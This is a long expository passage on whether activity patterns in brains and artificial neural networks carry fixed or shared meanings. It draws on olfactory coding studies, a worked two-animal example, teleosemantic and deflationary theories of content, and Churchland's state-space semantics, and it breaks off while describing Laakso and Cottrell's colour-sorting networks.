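# Whether neural codes carry fixed, shared meanings across individual animals and artificial networks

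## What it would mean for two brains to share a code

A neural code is the regular relation between what happens in the world and the activity of a set of neurons, the cells that carry electrical signals in the nervous system. Neuroscientists study these codes by presenting a stimulus, such as an odour, and recording which neurons respond and how strongly. In some parts of the brain, the responses are nearly the same in every member of a species, while in others they vary between individuals. According to Schaffer, Stettler and colleagues (2018), in *Odor Perception on the Two Sides of the Brain*, neurons in the piriform cortex, a region of the mammalian brain that processes smell, receive input from a random collection of sources, which implies that one odour will activate different neurons in two individuals, and even in the left and right halves of one brain. Murthy, Fiete and Laurent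 (2008) found similar variation in fruit flies, in *Testing Odor Response Stereotypy in the Drosophila Mushroom Body*. They compared 27 cells of one narrow type, each from a different fly, and only one of the 351 possible pairs had the same profile of responses, although flies of that age can learn to recognise odours well.

So two animals can recognise the same smell with different neural activity. Something similar happens in artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units that loosely resemble neurons. Two networks that learn the same task from different starting points can encode the same input differently. Does this show that internal patterns have no meaning of their own, that two individuals never have states with the same meaning, or neither?

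A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Many neurons fire a little even at rest, so we can conveniently express a response as a positive or negative change from that baseline. An activity pattern is the list of a set of neurons' responses to one stimulus. Each pattern is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so the responses of two neurons can be plotted on a sheet of paper, while those of a thousand neurons need a space with a thousand axes.

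A readout is anything that uses a pattern as input. It may be a later group of neurons or a decoder, which is a researcher's program for estimating the stimulus from the recording. The simplest readout multiplies each neuron's response by a weight and adds up the results. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that researchers often restrict their decoders to this form because they assume a single downstream neuron could compute the same sum.

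Philosophers also distinguish between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, here the activity pattern, and the content is what it represents, here perhaps the presence of a certain odour. Philosophers disagree about how a vehicle gets its content. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find that researchers use at least three standards for representation. The loosest requires only that a state carry information about something. A stricter one requires that the information be in a form the system could use, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it.

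### Fixed meaning and shared meaning

The inference under examination runs as follows.

1. The same stimulus evokes different activity patterns in two individuals.
2. If activity patterns had a fixed and shared meaning, the same stimulus would evoke the same pattern in both.
3. Therefore activity patterns have no fixed and shared meaning.

The conclusion conflates two claims. A pattern has a fixed meaning if it means the same thing whenever it occurs, in any brain or network. Two individuals have a shared meaning if each has some state with the same content, whether or not the states look alike. For example, the letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German, so they have no fixed meaning, and a reader has to know which language is being used. But English and German speakers can still share the meaning of "dog", which German speakers write as "Hund". Meanings can therefore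 be shared even when the patterns that carry them have no fixed meaning.

This is enough to reject premise 2 where shared meaning is concerned. Premise 1 is also a weaker objection to fixed meaning than it looks. English has both "couch" and "sofa", but that doesn't make the meaning of either word vary between speakers. Two patterns for one odour could likewise be synonyms, each meaning that odour in any brain where it occurred. A "gift" case, in which the same pattern goes with one odour in one animal and a different odour in another, would count against fixed meaning. Random wiring makes such cases likely, but they are a further finding, and establishing one requires a way to tell when two animals have the same pattern.

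Skarda and Freeman (1987) made an argument close to the one above in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*. They described recordings from 64 electrodes on the olfactory bulb, an early stage of smell processing, in each of five rabbits. The thirsty rabbits learned to lick in response to an odour followed by water and only to sniff at an odour followed by nothing. When the experimenters introduced a new rewarded odour, or stopped rewarding an old one, the whole set of activity patterns appeared to change, though the change was only about 7 per cent as large as the ordinary variation between sessions. No two occurrences of a pattern were identical. They concluded that whatever "meaning" the patterns have is "embedded in the self-organized matrix of the entire brain".

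That denies fixed meaning but doesn't address whether two rabbits could share one. John Barnden, a computer scientist, replied in the same journal issue that the rest of the brain might extract whatever part or aspect of the pattern stays constant. The recordings give Barnden's reply some support. Researchers could distinguish the two odours from the patterns in the four rabbits that responded differently to them, but not in the fifth, which failed the task. Something in the patterns was therefore constant enough for researchers to tell the odours apart, and perhaps for the rabbit's brain to do the same.

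*Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2019) challenges fixed meaning more generally, arguing that neural codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. An experimenter who knows which odour is in the tube can draw up a codebook, a table matching stimuli to responses. The animal's brain has no such independent way to know what is in the tube. If Brette is right, fixed meaning is a problem even within a single animal.

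### Four things that could be the same

"The same code" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that tests one of them may be no test of the others.

**The same cell responds similarly in both brains.** Testing this requires knowing which cell in one animal corresponds to which in another, by anatomy, ancestry or a genetic marker. Some insect neurons are easy to match because there is exactly one of them on each side of the brain. *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that one such locust neuron's responses to six odours had an average correlation of 0.66 between individuals.

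**The same pattern occurs across matched cells.** This comparison covers the responses of all the matched cells, so one agreeing cell is not enough. Human brain imaging compares voxels, which are small blocks of tissue, instead of cells. In *Decoding semantic representations in mind and brain*, Frisby, Halai and colleagues (2023) call a code "consistent" if matched voxels change in the same direction in different people when they think of, say, a cat, and "inconsistent" if the voxels become more active in some people and less active in others. Averaging over people would tend to cancel an inconsistent code, even if it were reliable within each person.

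**The representational geometry is the same.** Representational geometry is the set of distances or angles between the patterns that different stimuli evoke in one individual. Frisby and colleagues give the example of a code in which no single unit reveals anything about a cardinal, but the whole pattern does because it lies very close to the pattern for goldfinch, reasonably close to ostrich, and far from canoe. To compare two brains, a researcher tabulates how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of stimuli in each brain, then compares the two tables. This doesn't require matching individual neurons across brains, but it loses information about them. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) shows that the responses of individual neurons determine the geometry (given the noise), but that different responses can produce the same geometry. For example,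 rotating the whole set of patterns preserves every distance while giving each neuron a new mixture of the old responses.

**A readout uses the patterns in the same way.** Two animals' patterns are alike in this sense if each animal's readout responds to its own pattern by sending on the same signal or producing the same choice. Recording alone cannot establish this. Pohl and colleagues treat use as a causal matter, best tested by intervening on the neurons while holding the stimulus constant. Baker and colleagues describe a more drastic test for artificial networks, called stitching, in which researchers feed one network's activity into the later layers of another and measure how far performance drops. This tests whether one network's readout can work with another's patterns, which is a stricter requirement than both networks doing the same job.

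Two animals can also use a code in more or less similar ways, so saying that "both animals recognise it" can hide differences. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* reports that genetically identical flies encoded odours differently even at an early stage of processing, and that these differences correlated with which of two unpleasant odours each fly preferred.

### Two animals, two neurons, three odours

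An invented example shows how two codes can be the same in one of these ways but not in another. Animals A and B each have two recorded neurons, and the numbers are changes from baseline firing rate in arbitrary units.

| Odour | Pattern in A | Pattern in B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The cosine measures how closely two patterns, drawn as arrows from the origin, point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. All the arrows here have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries. For odour 2 it is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. By this measure the two animals' patterns have nothing in common for any odour, and no neuron gives the same response in both.

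However, comparing odours within each animal gives the same cosines in A and B: 0.8 between odours 1 and 2, 0.6 between odours 2 and 3, and 0 between odours 1 and 3. The cosines match because B's patterns are A's patterns after a quarter turn, which sends every point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), and turning all the patterns together does not change the angles between them.

A readout for odour 1 in A could have the weights (1, 0), so that it takes input only from neuron 1. Its outputs for the three odours are then 1, 0.8 and 0. If the readout is a cell that fires when its input passes 0.9, it fires only for odour 1. The same weights applied to B's patterns give 0, −0.6 and −1, so the cell never fires. But a readout in B with the weights (0, 1) gives 1, 0.8 and 0, the same outputs as in A. Every readout of this simple type in A has a counterpart in B, because turning the patterns and the weights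 by the same angle leaves every weighted sum unchanged.

The example also contains a "gift" case, in which the pattern (0, 1) goes with odour 3 in A and with odour 1 in B. If the pattern had a fixed meaning, one of the animals would have to be misreading it, yet each animal's own readout decodes it without error. If having the same use is enough for having the same content, then (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B mean the same thing, as "dog" and "Hund" do.

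A defender of fixed meaning might object that (0, 1) in A and (0, 1) in B are not the same pattern, since the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary. Swapping the labels of B's neurons changes the cosines between the animals to 1, 0.28 and −1, so the patterns agree perfectly for odour 1 and are exactly opposed for odour 3. Neither numbering makes all three patterns agree. The objection has force where no anatomical fact favours one matching of cells over another. But in that case nothing settles when two brains have the same pattern, so the claim that the same pattern means the same thing in both has no definite sense. The geometry within each animal and the outputs of its own readout do not depend on the numbering.

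How similar two animals appear also depends on the measure. Across the three odours, neuron 1's responses in A and B have a correlation of about 0.90, because in both animals the neuron responds most to odour 1 and least to odour 3. For neuron 2, the correlation is about −0.90. Correlation does not reflect the absolute size of responses, as Mittal and colleagues note, so a study that reported only neuron 1's correlation would make these two animals look very similar.

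Measures of information, by contrast, cannot detect the mismatch. Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of a response *r* to a feature *s* as *I*(*s*; *r*)/*H*(*s*), where *H*(*s*) is the uncertainty about the feature and *I*(*s*; *r*) is how much knowing the response reduces it. With three equally likely odours, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Each pattern identifies the odour, so sensitivity is 1 in both A and B. It would still be 1 if someone shuffled which of B's patterns went with which odour. High sensitivity in both animals shows that each has a code, but it is not evidence that the codes agree.

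The example makes shared meaning look easier to achieve than it would be in real brains. Equal geometry guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Someone who knew the rotation supplied B's weights, whereas a real brain has to arrive at its readouts through growth or learning. The two codes also differ in how easy they are to use. A readout tuned to odour 2 has the weights (0.8, 0.6) in A and (−0.6, 0.8) in B, so only B needs an inhibitory connection. In a large brain, a rotation could turn a readout from a handful of cells into one from thousands. Since real neurons connect to relatively few others, Baker and colleagues caution that rotated patterns may not always count as equivalent.

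Two codes can also have the same use without having the same geometry. If we change B's pattern for odour 2 to (0, 0.8), the readout for odour 1 still gives 1, 0.8 and 0, though the patterns for odours 1 and 2 now point in the same direction. So if an experiment finds that two animals make the same choice about one odour, we learn rather little about how their other patterns are arranged.

The hardest question the example leaves open is what gives a pattern its content. Imagine an animal C whose neurons give A's three patterns in response to three sounds. C's geometry matches A's exactly, yet it would be odd to say that C's patterns are about smells. Frisby and colleagues argue that similarities among patterns need a labelling scheme that settles which content goes with which pattern. In the example, the table's first column provides that scheme. Philosophers disagree about what provides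 it in a brain. Some appeal to a pattern's causes, functions and uses, while others hope that the relations among patterns can explain more about content than animal C suggests.

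## Accounts that derive meaning from causes, functions and use

Animal C's neurons give the same three patterns as animal A's, but in response to sounds. It seems natural to conclude that C's patterns are about sounds, because sounds cause them. On what philosophers call the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Odour 1 causes the pattern (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, so both patterns mean odour 1. But in A, odour 3 causes (0, 1), so there it means odour 3. On this theory, A and B share meanings, although no pattern has a fixed meaning.

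The theory leaves no room for mistakes, a difficulty philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose A and B have each learned to lick at odour 1, because water follows it, and that a new odour, odour 4, happens to evoke (1, 0) in A, the same pattern as odour 1. A licks and gets nothing. A seems to have mistaken odour 4 for odour 1, but if a pattern represents whatever causes it, then (1, 0) means "odour 1 or odour 4", and A made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. On the crude theory, the person's thought was about cats or crumpled paper, so it was not mistaken either.

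Fred Dretske, a philosopher who applied information theory to the mind, started from a stricter relation, indication. A state indicates a condition if the condition is certain given the state, as long as the right background circumstances hold. In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. If people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor.

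Representation must differ from indication, because a representation can be wrong and a state cannot indicate a condition that does not hold. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and that it can acquire this function through learning. A's training makes (1, 0) cause licking because that pattern indicates odour 1, so the pattern acquires the function of indicating that odour. When odour 4 later evokes the pattern, the pattern does not perform its function, and we can call this an error. B's training gives (0, 1) the same function, so the two patterns have the same content.

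Certainty is a demanding requirement for neurons because they are noisy. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* describes newer theories that do not require it. On these theories, meaning depends on whether a state raises the probability of a condition more than any other representation does. Suppose odour 2 evokes (1, 0) in A on one presentation in ten. If the three original odours are equally common, the probability of odour 1 given (1, 0) is 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. No other pattern makes odour 1 as likely, so (1, 0) still means odour 1, and the occasions when odour 2 evokes it are errors.

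Dretske also worried about whether a state represents a nearby cause or a more distant one. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment free of the oxygen that harms them. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. The magnets have then misrepresented the bacteria's surroundings if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. A's pattern raises the same difficulty, since it indicates activity in A's nose as well as odour 1. Two animals whose noses respond a little differently could share a meaning if their patterns represent odour 1, but not if each pattern represents only the activity in its owner's nose.

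### Functions and the frog's fly-detector

Teleosemantic theories explain content by biological function. On the usual view, a trait's function is whatever its ancestors did that caused natural selection to favour it. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped animals survive. A diseased heart that pumps poorly still has this function, which is why function seems promising for explaining error.

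Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, explains a state's content in terms of its consumer, the system that responds to it. A honeybee returning from nectar performs a dance, and the direction and distance that other bees then fly depend on it. Shea (2018) explains in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that two seconds of vertical waggling might mean that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. The dance has that content because flying there after such a dance helped past colonies survive when there was nectar in that place. A dance can therefore be false if there is no nectar there today.

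The standard test case for these theories is the frog, which darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Philosophers have variously proposed that the brain state that triggers this response represents a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing. The choice determines when the frog is wrong. If an experimenter flicks a dark pellet past it, the frog makes an error only if the brain state represents a fly or food.

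The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether the frog's neural signal means "fly" or "small dark thing". If the small dark things in the frog's habitat were always flies, snapping at small dark things was as useful as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that selection favours traits for particular effects, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood rather than for making noise. This doesn't help much with the frog, because it got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both the look of the prey and its food value contributed to the frog's survival.

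Millikan's answer is frog food, because the consumer, the frog's prey-catching system, helped frogs survive only when there was food where the frog snapped. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, looked instead at what the visual system evolved to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutrients, so evolution cannot have selected them to respond to nutrients. She concluded that the content is something small, dark and moving. Frogs can still make errors on her account. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand.

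Paul Pietroski, a philosopher of language, devised a story in which Millikan's answer seems strange. A mutation gives some members of a colour-blind species, the kimu, a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in this direction, even in a kimu that has never seen a snorf and would walk into a group of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Otherwise, Millikan argues, a tortoise could not represent something as food, since nobody can see nutritional value. Neander's theory gives a more intuitive answer about the kimu, but it applies only to sensory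 states and leaves unexplained how animals get from those to thoughts about food.

The dispute can affect whether two animals share a meaning when their lives differ. Frogs have similar lives, so they share a meaning whether they represent food or small dark things. But suppose that water follows odour 1 in A's training, while an electric shock follows it in B's, so that A learns to lick and B learns to flee. If the consumer's needs fix content, A's pattern means something like "water" and B's means something like "danger". If content depends on what the sensory system has the function of responding to, both patterns mean odour 1. So two researchers could agree on every fact about the animals' neurons and behaviour and still disagree about whether the animals share a meaning.

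### Codes that each animal has to learn

Natural selection can explain the content of a frog's fly-detector because frogs inherit the detector. It is less clear how selection could explain the content of an activity pattern in the piriform cortex, where wiring appears to be random. Evolution cannot have selected the pattern (1, 0) for indicating odour 1 if that pattern goes with a different odour in almost every animal.

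Millikan's solution is that a learning mechanism can pass a function on to the states it produces. Infants seem to have a mechanism for recognising the faces around them. When a baby learns his father's face, the new state acquires the function of tracking his father, although evolution did not select for tracking that particular man. Shea accepts this for specialised mechanisms but doubts that it works for general-purpose ones. If we learn the song of a loon, a water bird, through a mechanism that simply picks up regularities in sound, the mechanism's evolutionary function does not determine whether the new state is about loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound.

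In Shea's own theory, functions can come from natural selection, learning from feedback, or the contribution a behaviour makes to an organism's staying alive. Any of these can stabilise an outcome, making it something the animal can succeed or fail at. Shea calls such outcomes task functions. The animal achieves them through internal states and processes, and these states must bear some useful relation to the world, such as correlating with a feature of it or, in some cases, having a structure that mirrors it. A state's content comes from the relation that explains how the animal performs its task.

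On this theory, getting water by licking at odour 1 is a task function in A, because water rewarded the licking and so stabilised it. The pattern (1, 0) causes the licking. It also correlates with odour 1, which explains why A tends to lick when water is coming. So (1, 0) means odour 1 in A. By the same reasoning, (0, 1) means odour 1 in B. The two patterns need not look alike, as long as each animal has some state that correlates with odour 1 and causes the licking.

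The argument does require facts from outside the pattern. Shea points out that one pattern can have different meanings even within a single brain. The same pattern might represent a location when the brain processes it in one way, and an episode from the animal's past when the brain processes it in another. If that is right, knowing exactly which neurons fired, and how fast, would not be enough to work out what the firing meant, even in an animal we had studied for years. We would also need to know what the rest of the brain was set up to do with it.

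On standard teleosemantics, content also depends on history. Philosophers illustrate this with swampman, an exact physical copy of a person formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on this view its brain states have no content. A swamp copy of A would have the pattern (1, 0) and would lick at odour 1, but the pattern would have no content. Many people find this hard to accept, since every prediction we could make about A would also hold for the copy. Shea replies that content serves to explain success and failure, and that nothing yet counts as success for a creature that has just appeared. He holds that once the copy starts to learn from its own results, its states begin to acquire content, without millions of years of evolution.

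Whatever one makes of swampman, the case shows that these theories separate pattern from content. A and B have the same content despite their different patterns, and A's copy shares A's pattern but, at first, not its content. A defender of fixed meaning could still point to inherited codes. If every frog has the same fly-detector with the same evolutionary history, then its activity means the same thing in every frog, and one codebook would work for the whole species. But that shared meaning would come from the frogs' common history, and the same activity in a different kind of animal could mean something else.

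Shea's theory also does not require identifying a consumer for each state. In the bees' case the consumer is another bee, but Shea cites the philosopher Rosa Cao on how hard it is to find consumers inside a brain. Brain areas send signals forwards, backwards and sideways, and there may be no part that takes in representations and produces behaviour. The two-animal example is simpler than a real cortex because a single readout cell plays this role.

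Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes at least four things that people mean by a representation:

- a thought or experience that a person can report
- a pattern of neural activity that varies with something of interest
- anything that plays a certain role, such as standing for something or carrying information for a user
- a scheme that maps a whole class of contents onto a class of physical states

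Whether animals A and B have the same representation of odour 1 depends on what "representation" means. If it means a pattern of activity, their representations differ. If it means whatever plays the role of standing for odour 1, they both have one. If it means the mapping scheme, the table that pairs odours with patterns, they differ because their tables do not match. Some apparent disagreements about whether brains "represent things in the same way" may come only from using the word in different senses.

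### Does a code need someone to read it?

Neither A nor B has a codebook to consult, and the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette objected to neural codes for this reason. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain* also points out that a code depends on details of the experiment that the experimenter knows but the neural response does not contain. For example, neuron 1 in A responds at 0.8 to odour 2. An experimenter who uses only three odours, each at one strength, can infer odour 2 from that number. In an experiment that also varied the strength, 0.8 might equally be the response to a weaker dose of odour 1.

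In *Neural coding*, Brette (2019) answers published commentaries and develops the argument into a dilemma. Encodings need a reader. If the reader is the experimenter, the code explains nothing about how the brain works. If the reader is inside the brain, we have to explain how it understands what it reads, which is what we wanted to explain originally. Mirski and Bickhard, who commented in support, describe the result as an infinite regress of "interpretive homunculi", readers who each need a smaller reader inside them.

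Several commentators tried to defend the idea of a neural code. Schultz and Gava defined the code as the rules by which sensory events map onto neural activity, a definition that involves no reader. Brette objects that the cells that make the heart beat also fire faster when an animal runs. Schultz and Gava want to deny that these cells encode running speed, but Brette argues that their definition gives no reason to deny it. De Wit and colleagues conceded that researchers too often study what they themselves can decode, and proposed studying what the brain could decode instead. But a decoder turns a signal back into the original message, and Brette points out that a brain does not turn its activity back into odours. Lehky and Sereno looked for meaning in the relations among the responses of whole populations of neurons, but according to Brette, it is again the observer who notices those relations.

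Garson defends the idea of a neural code on more practical grounds. Edgar Adrian, who recorded from single nerve fibres in the early twentieth century, thought of their activity as a code, and Garson doubts that Adrian could have asked how spikes relate to the strength of a stimulus without that idea. Brette replies that scientists study how atmospheric pressure relates to rain without supposing that one is a code for the other.

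Shea gives a better answer, although it was not written as a reply to Brette. A bee that follows a dance needs only a disposition to fly to the right place; it does not have to understand the dance. The dance means what it does because bees have this disposition and it has served them well. Likewise, when the readout in A fires, A licks and water arrives, which is why the connection persists. The readout does not look up (1, 0) in a table and find "odour 1". Because the meaning follows from the use, no inner reader has to know the meaning in advance.

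This stops the regress, but only by accepting Brette's point that a pattern considered alone has no meaning. Brette proposes to understand representation in terms of processes with certain properties, which is fairly close to Shea's proposal. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether "code" is a helpful word for such processes, and Brette allows that it may be harmless for the early stages of sensation, such as signals in the optic nerve. Brette's argument counts against fixed meaning but not against shared meaning, because the relevant processes in two animals could still concern the same odour.

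### Content as a gloss

A more radical response to the frog dispute is to deny that any natural fact settles it. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan accepts that brains contain real vehicles and that these cause behaviour. But Egan regards their content as an "intentional gloss", a description that theorists add to connect the workings of a mechanism to the ability they want to explain, such as seeing or grasping. The theory of the mechanism covers what it computes, how it computes it, and which features of the world its states normally go with. Egan holds that this is enough to explain the animal's success without mentioning content.

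On this view, the frog's state has no single correct content. A biologist explaining how frogs survive in a pond will probably say it represents a fly. A biologist explaining how the frog's visual system works may say it represents a small, dark, moving thing. Egan thinks the purposes of an explanation determine the content, and that teleosemanticists have failed to agree because they are looking for a natural fact that determines it.

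However, theorists cannot assign whatever content they like. Egan remarks that we could interpret a system's states as stock prices only if the states kept track of the market. Similarly, nobody could justify saying that (0, 1) means odour 3 in B, because odour 1 causes it there. Within those limits, whether A and B share a content depends partly on what we want to explain. If we want to explain why both animals lick when odour 1 appears, it makes sense to give (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B the same gloss. If A learned to lick and B to flee, a theorist of smell might still give them the same gloss, while a theorist of motivation might not. Different patterns can have the same content on this view too, but the sameness is less of a discovery about the animals than it would be for Millikan or Shea.

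Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that this position is stable. Neander argues that a view like Egan's, when pressed, risks becoming one of three familiar ones: dualism, on which content is something over and above the physical world; eliminativism, on which there is no content; or naturalism, on which natural facts explain content. In the case of A and B, if content depends mostly on what each pattern tracks, the view looks like naturalism that allows some borderline cases. If the theorist's purposes matter more, it is hard to see in what sense the animals themselves represent anything.

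Egan has criticised Shea from the other direction, arguing that his theory relies on pragmatic choices without recognising them and leaves content with nothing to explain. Shea maintains that the relevant facts, such as what learning has stabilised and what correlates with what, would hold whether or not anyone took an interest in them. The two-animal example suggests that both are partly right. The similarities between (1, 0) and (0, 1) are facts about the animals' training and wiring, but the two also differ in many ways, and someone has to decide which similarities are enough for them to have the same content.

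### How neuroscientists use the word

Asking neuroscientists what they mean by "representation" may not settle these questions. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed researchers across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the field uses the term in a confused and unclear way, according to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *Representations in Minds and Brains*. They later suggested that this may not be so bad, since a loose term can help people in different disciplines talk to each other.

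Baker and colleagues let researchers choose among the three standards described earlier: information, usability and actual use. They do not rank these standards, because each suits different research. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which standard they used when thinking about representations and which they applied in their publications. Some visitors applied a looser standard in their publications than in their thinking, but none applied a stricter one. The poll was informal and small, so it shows little about the field as a whole. But it suggests that a paper reporting that neurons "represent" an odour may have tested only whether they carry information about it, even if its authors believe something stronger.

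The choice of standard affects what counts as a misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues describe a person who wears prism glasses that flip the visual image and so reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries just as much information about the object as anyone else's, so by the information standard there is no misrepresentation. We can find the error only by considering how the brain uses the information. But evidence of use can still leave the content unclear. Researchers have known for decades which part of the frog's brain drives its tongue, but they have not been able to determine from this whether the content is food or small moving things.

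The choice also affects what two brains can share. A person's retina carries enough information to identify objects, but it is so tangled that the rest of the visual system is needed to extract it. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its contents only for someone with the key. Similarly, a person's retina might represent a cat for that person but not for anyone else who recorded from it. One state can also represent different things for different users. For example, the state that makes a baby cry may represent discomfort for the baby, but a need for help for the baby and parent together.

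A and B both meet the information and usability standards, and would do so even if neither animal ever acted on its patterns. Suppose we cut the connection from B's neurons to its readout. B's patterns would not change, and a researcher's decoder would work as well as before, but only A would still be using its pattern to represent odour 1. Baker and colleagues observe that almost all existing quantitative tools for comparing representations measure information or usability. A study using one of them could find a perfect match between A and B even though B can no longer act on what it smells.

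## Accounts that derive meaning from relations among patterns

The angles between A's patterns match those between B's. On the causal and functional theories, this match is incidental, and A and B could share meanings even if the angles were quite different. Other theorists think the match matters a great deal, because they hold that a pattern has its content at least partly because of where it lies among the other patterns in the same brain.

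The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave this idea its best-known form in 1970. They argued that the internal state for a square need not be square, as long as it is more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for, say, a flash of green light. They called this second-order isomorphism, because relations among internal states match relations among things, even though the states need not resemble the things.

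The match can be more or less complete. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the difference between odours *i* and *j*, and *D*(*i*, *j*) the distance between the patterns they evoke. At a minimum, different odours must evoke different patterns. An animal could then tell familiar odours apart, but could not use its patterns to infer anything about a new one. A fuller match also preserves nearest neighbours, so that the odour most like odour *i* evokes the pattern closest to odour *i*'s. The fullest match preserves the order of all the differences, so that whenever *d*(*i*, *j*) is less than *d*(*k*, *l*), *D*(*i*, *j*) is less than *D*(*k*, *l*). With enough odours, that order alone is sufficient to reconstruct their arrangement, apart from rotation, reflection and scale.

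An animal encounters only a limited number of odours, so it has to guess about new ones. If A has learned to lick at odour 1, it might reasonably lick at a new odour whose pattern lies near (1, 0), but this will bring water only if odours with nearby patterns tend to be alike in whether they come with water.

If A and B both preserve the order of the differences among odours, the distances in A have the same order as those in B. A and B would then share something that doesn't depend on which neurons fire, so this is a natural way to explain how meaning can be shared without being fixed. One difficulty is that two odours can be similar in one respect, such as their chemistry, and different in another, such as whether they signal danger.

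### Churchland's spaces and the problem of the axes

The philosopher Paul Churchland developed the idea into a theory of meaning called state-space semantics. *Neurosemantics* (Churchland, 2007) describes concepts as points, regions or paths that have a functional role in a space of neural activity, whereas the rival view treats them as similar to words in an internal language. In Churchland's theory, two concepts are similar in meaning if they lie close together in this space. His main illustration is an imaginary artificial network that sorts photographs of faces into four families, one of which is the Hatfields. After training, photographs of Hatfields evoke patterns close to one point, the Hatfield prototype, and the region around that point serves as the network's concept of a Hatfield.

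In 1992 Jerry Fodor and the philosopher of language Ernie Lepore objected that Churchland's account only compares concepts within a single space. To compare my concept of a Hatfield with yours, we need to know whether our spaces are the same, which seems to require that they have the same axes. If an axis stands for the width of a person's nose in my space and for the person's weight in yours, the same coordinates will mean different things. But saying that two axes have the same meaning relies on the notion that Churchland set out to explain.

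*All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) restates this objection along with some related ones. It asks what determines which properties are axes, since we could locate apples in a space of colours, typical apples being red, but could also locate red in a space of fruits. It is also unclear what gives the axes their meanings. If each axis gets its meaning from a position in some further space, we have a regress. If it gets its meaning from what causes activity along it, then we could explain the concept of a dog in the same way, by its causal relation to dogs, and we would not need the space.

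People also have different beliefs. Suppose you know roughly how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on an axis that my conceptual space lacks. Unless something determines which axes matter, a concept's meaning will depend on everything its owner believes, as semantic holism claims, and probably no two people will ever share a concept.

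Churchland replied in 1998 by no longer basing meaning on the axes. According to *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, a Portuguese review of the dispute, Churchland conceded that the earlier theory may have assumed that axes get their meaning from the senses. That assumption could not explain shared concepts, because people differ in how many neurons they have and what each neuron responds to. On the revised theory, a pattern's content depends on its position relative to the other meaningful patterns in the same space and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

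Two face networks might put the Hatfield prototype in quite different places. But if we join each network's four prototypes with straight lines, the two resulting solids can have the same shape, even if one network has more neurons than the other. In the same way, a triangle keeps its shape whether we draw it on paper or hang it in a room. The three patterns in A and the three in B also form the same triangle.

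### Networks that learned to sort colours

For evidence, Churchland relied on simulations by the philosopher Aarre Laakso and the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared networks by the distances between their activity patterns. For *m* stimuli, each network has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 such distances, and the similarity of two networks is the correlation between their lists of distances. In A, the distances are 0.63 between odours 1 and 2, 0.89 between odours 2 and 3, and 1.41 between odours 1 and 3. B has the same three distances, so the correlation is 1. Moving, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging all of a network's patterns together does not change the correlation.

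The networks learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each had a layer of input units, a hidden layer in the middle, and five output units, one per colour. Laakso and Cottrell gave the samples to different networks in different forms, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

- The "real" encoding gave the light reflected at 12 wavelengths as 12 numbers between 0 and 1.
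- The "binary" encoding wrote each of those readings as eight ones and zeros, making 96 inputs.
- The "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five units, with the most activity in the units closest to its value.
- The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, as three digits. Because the list was in order of colour, these numbers did contain some information about colour.

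In the first experiment, five networks with three hidden units and different starting weights learned from each encoding. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8, except for those involving the sequential networks, which were somewhat lower.

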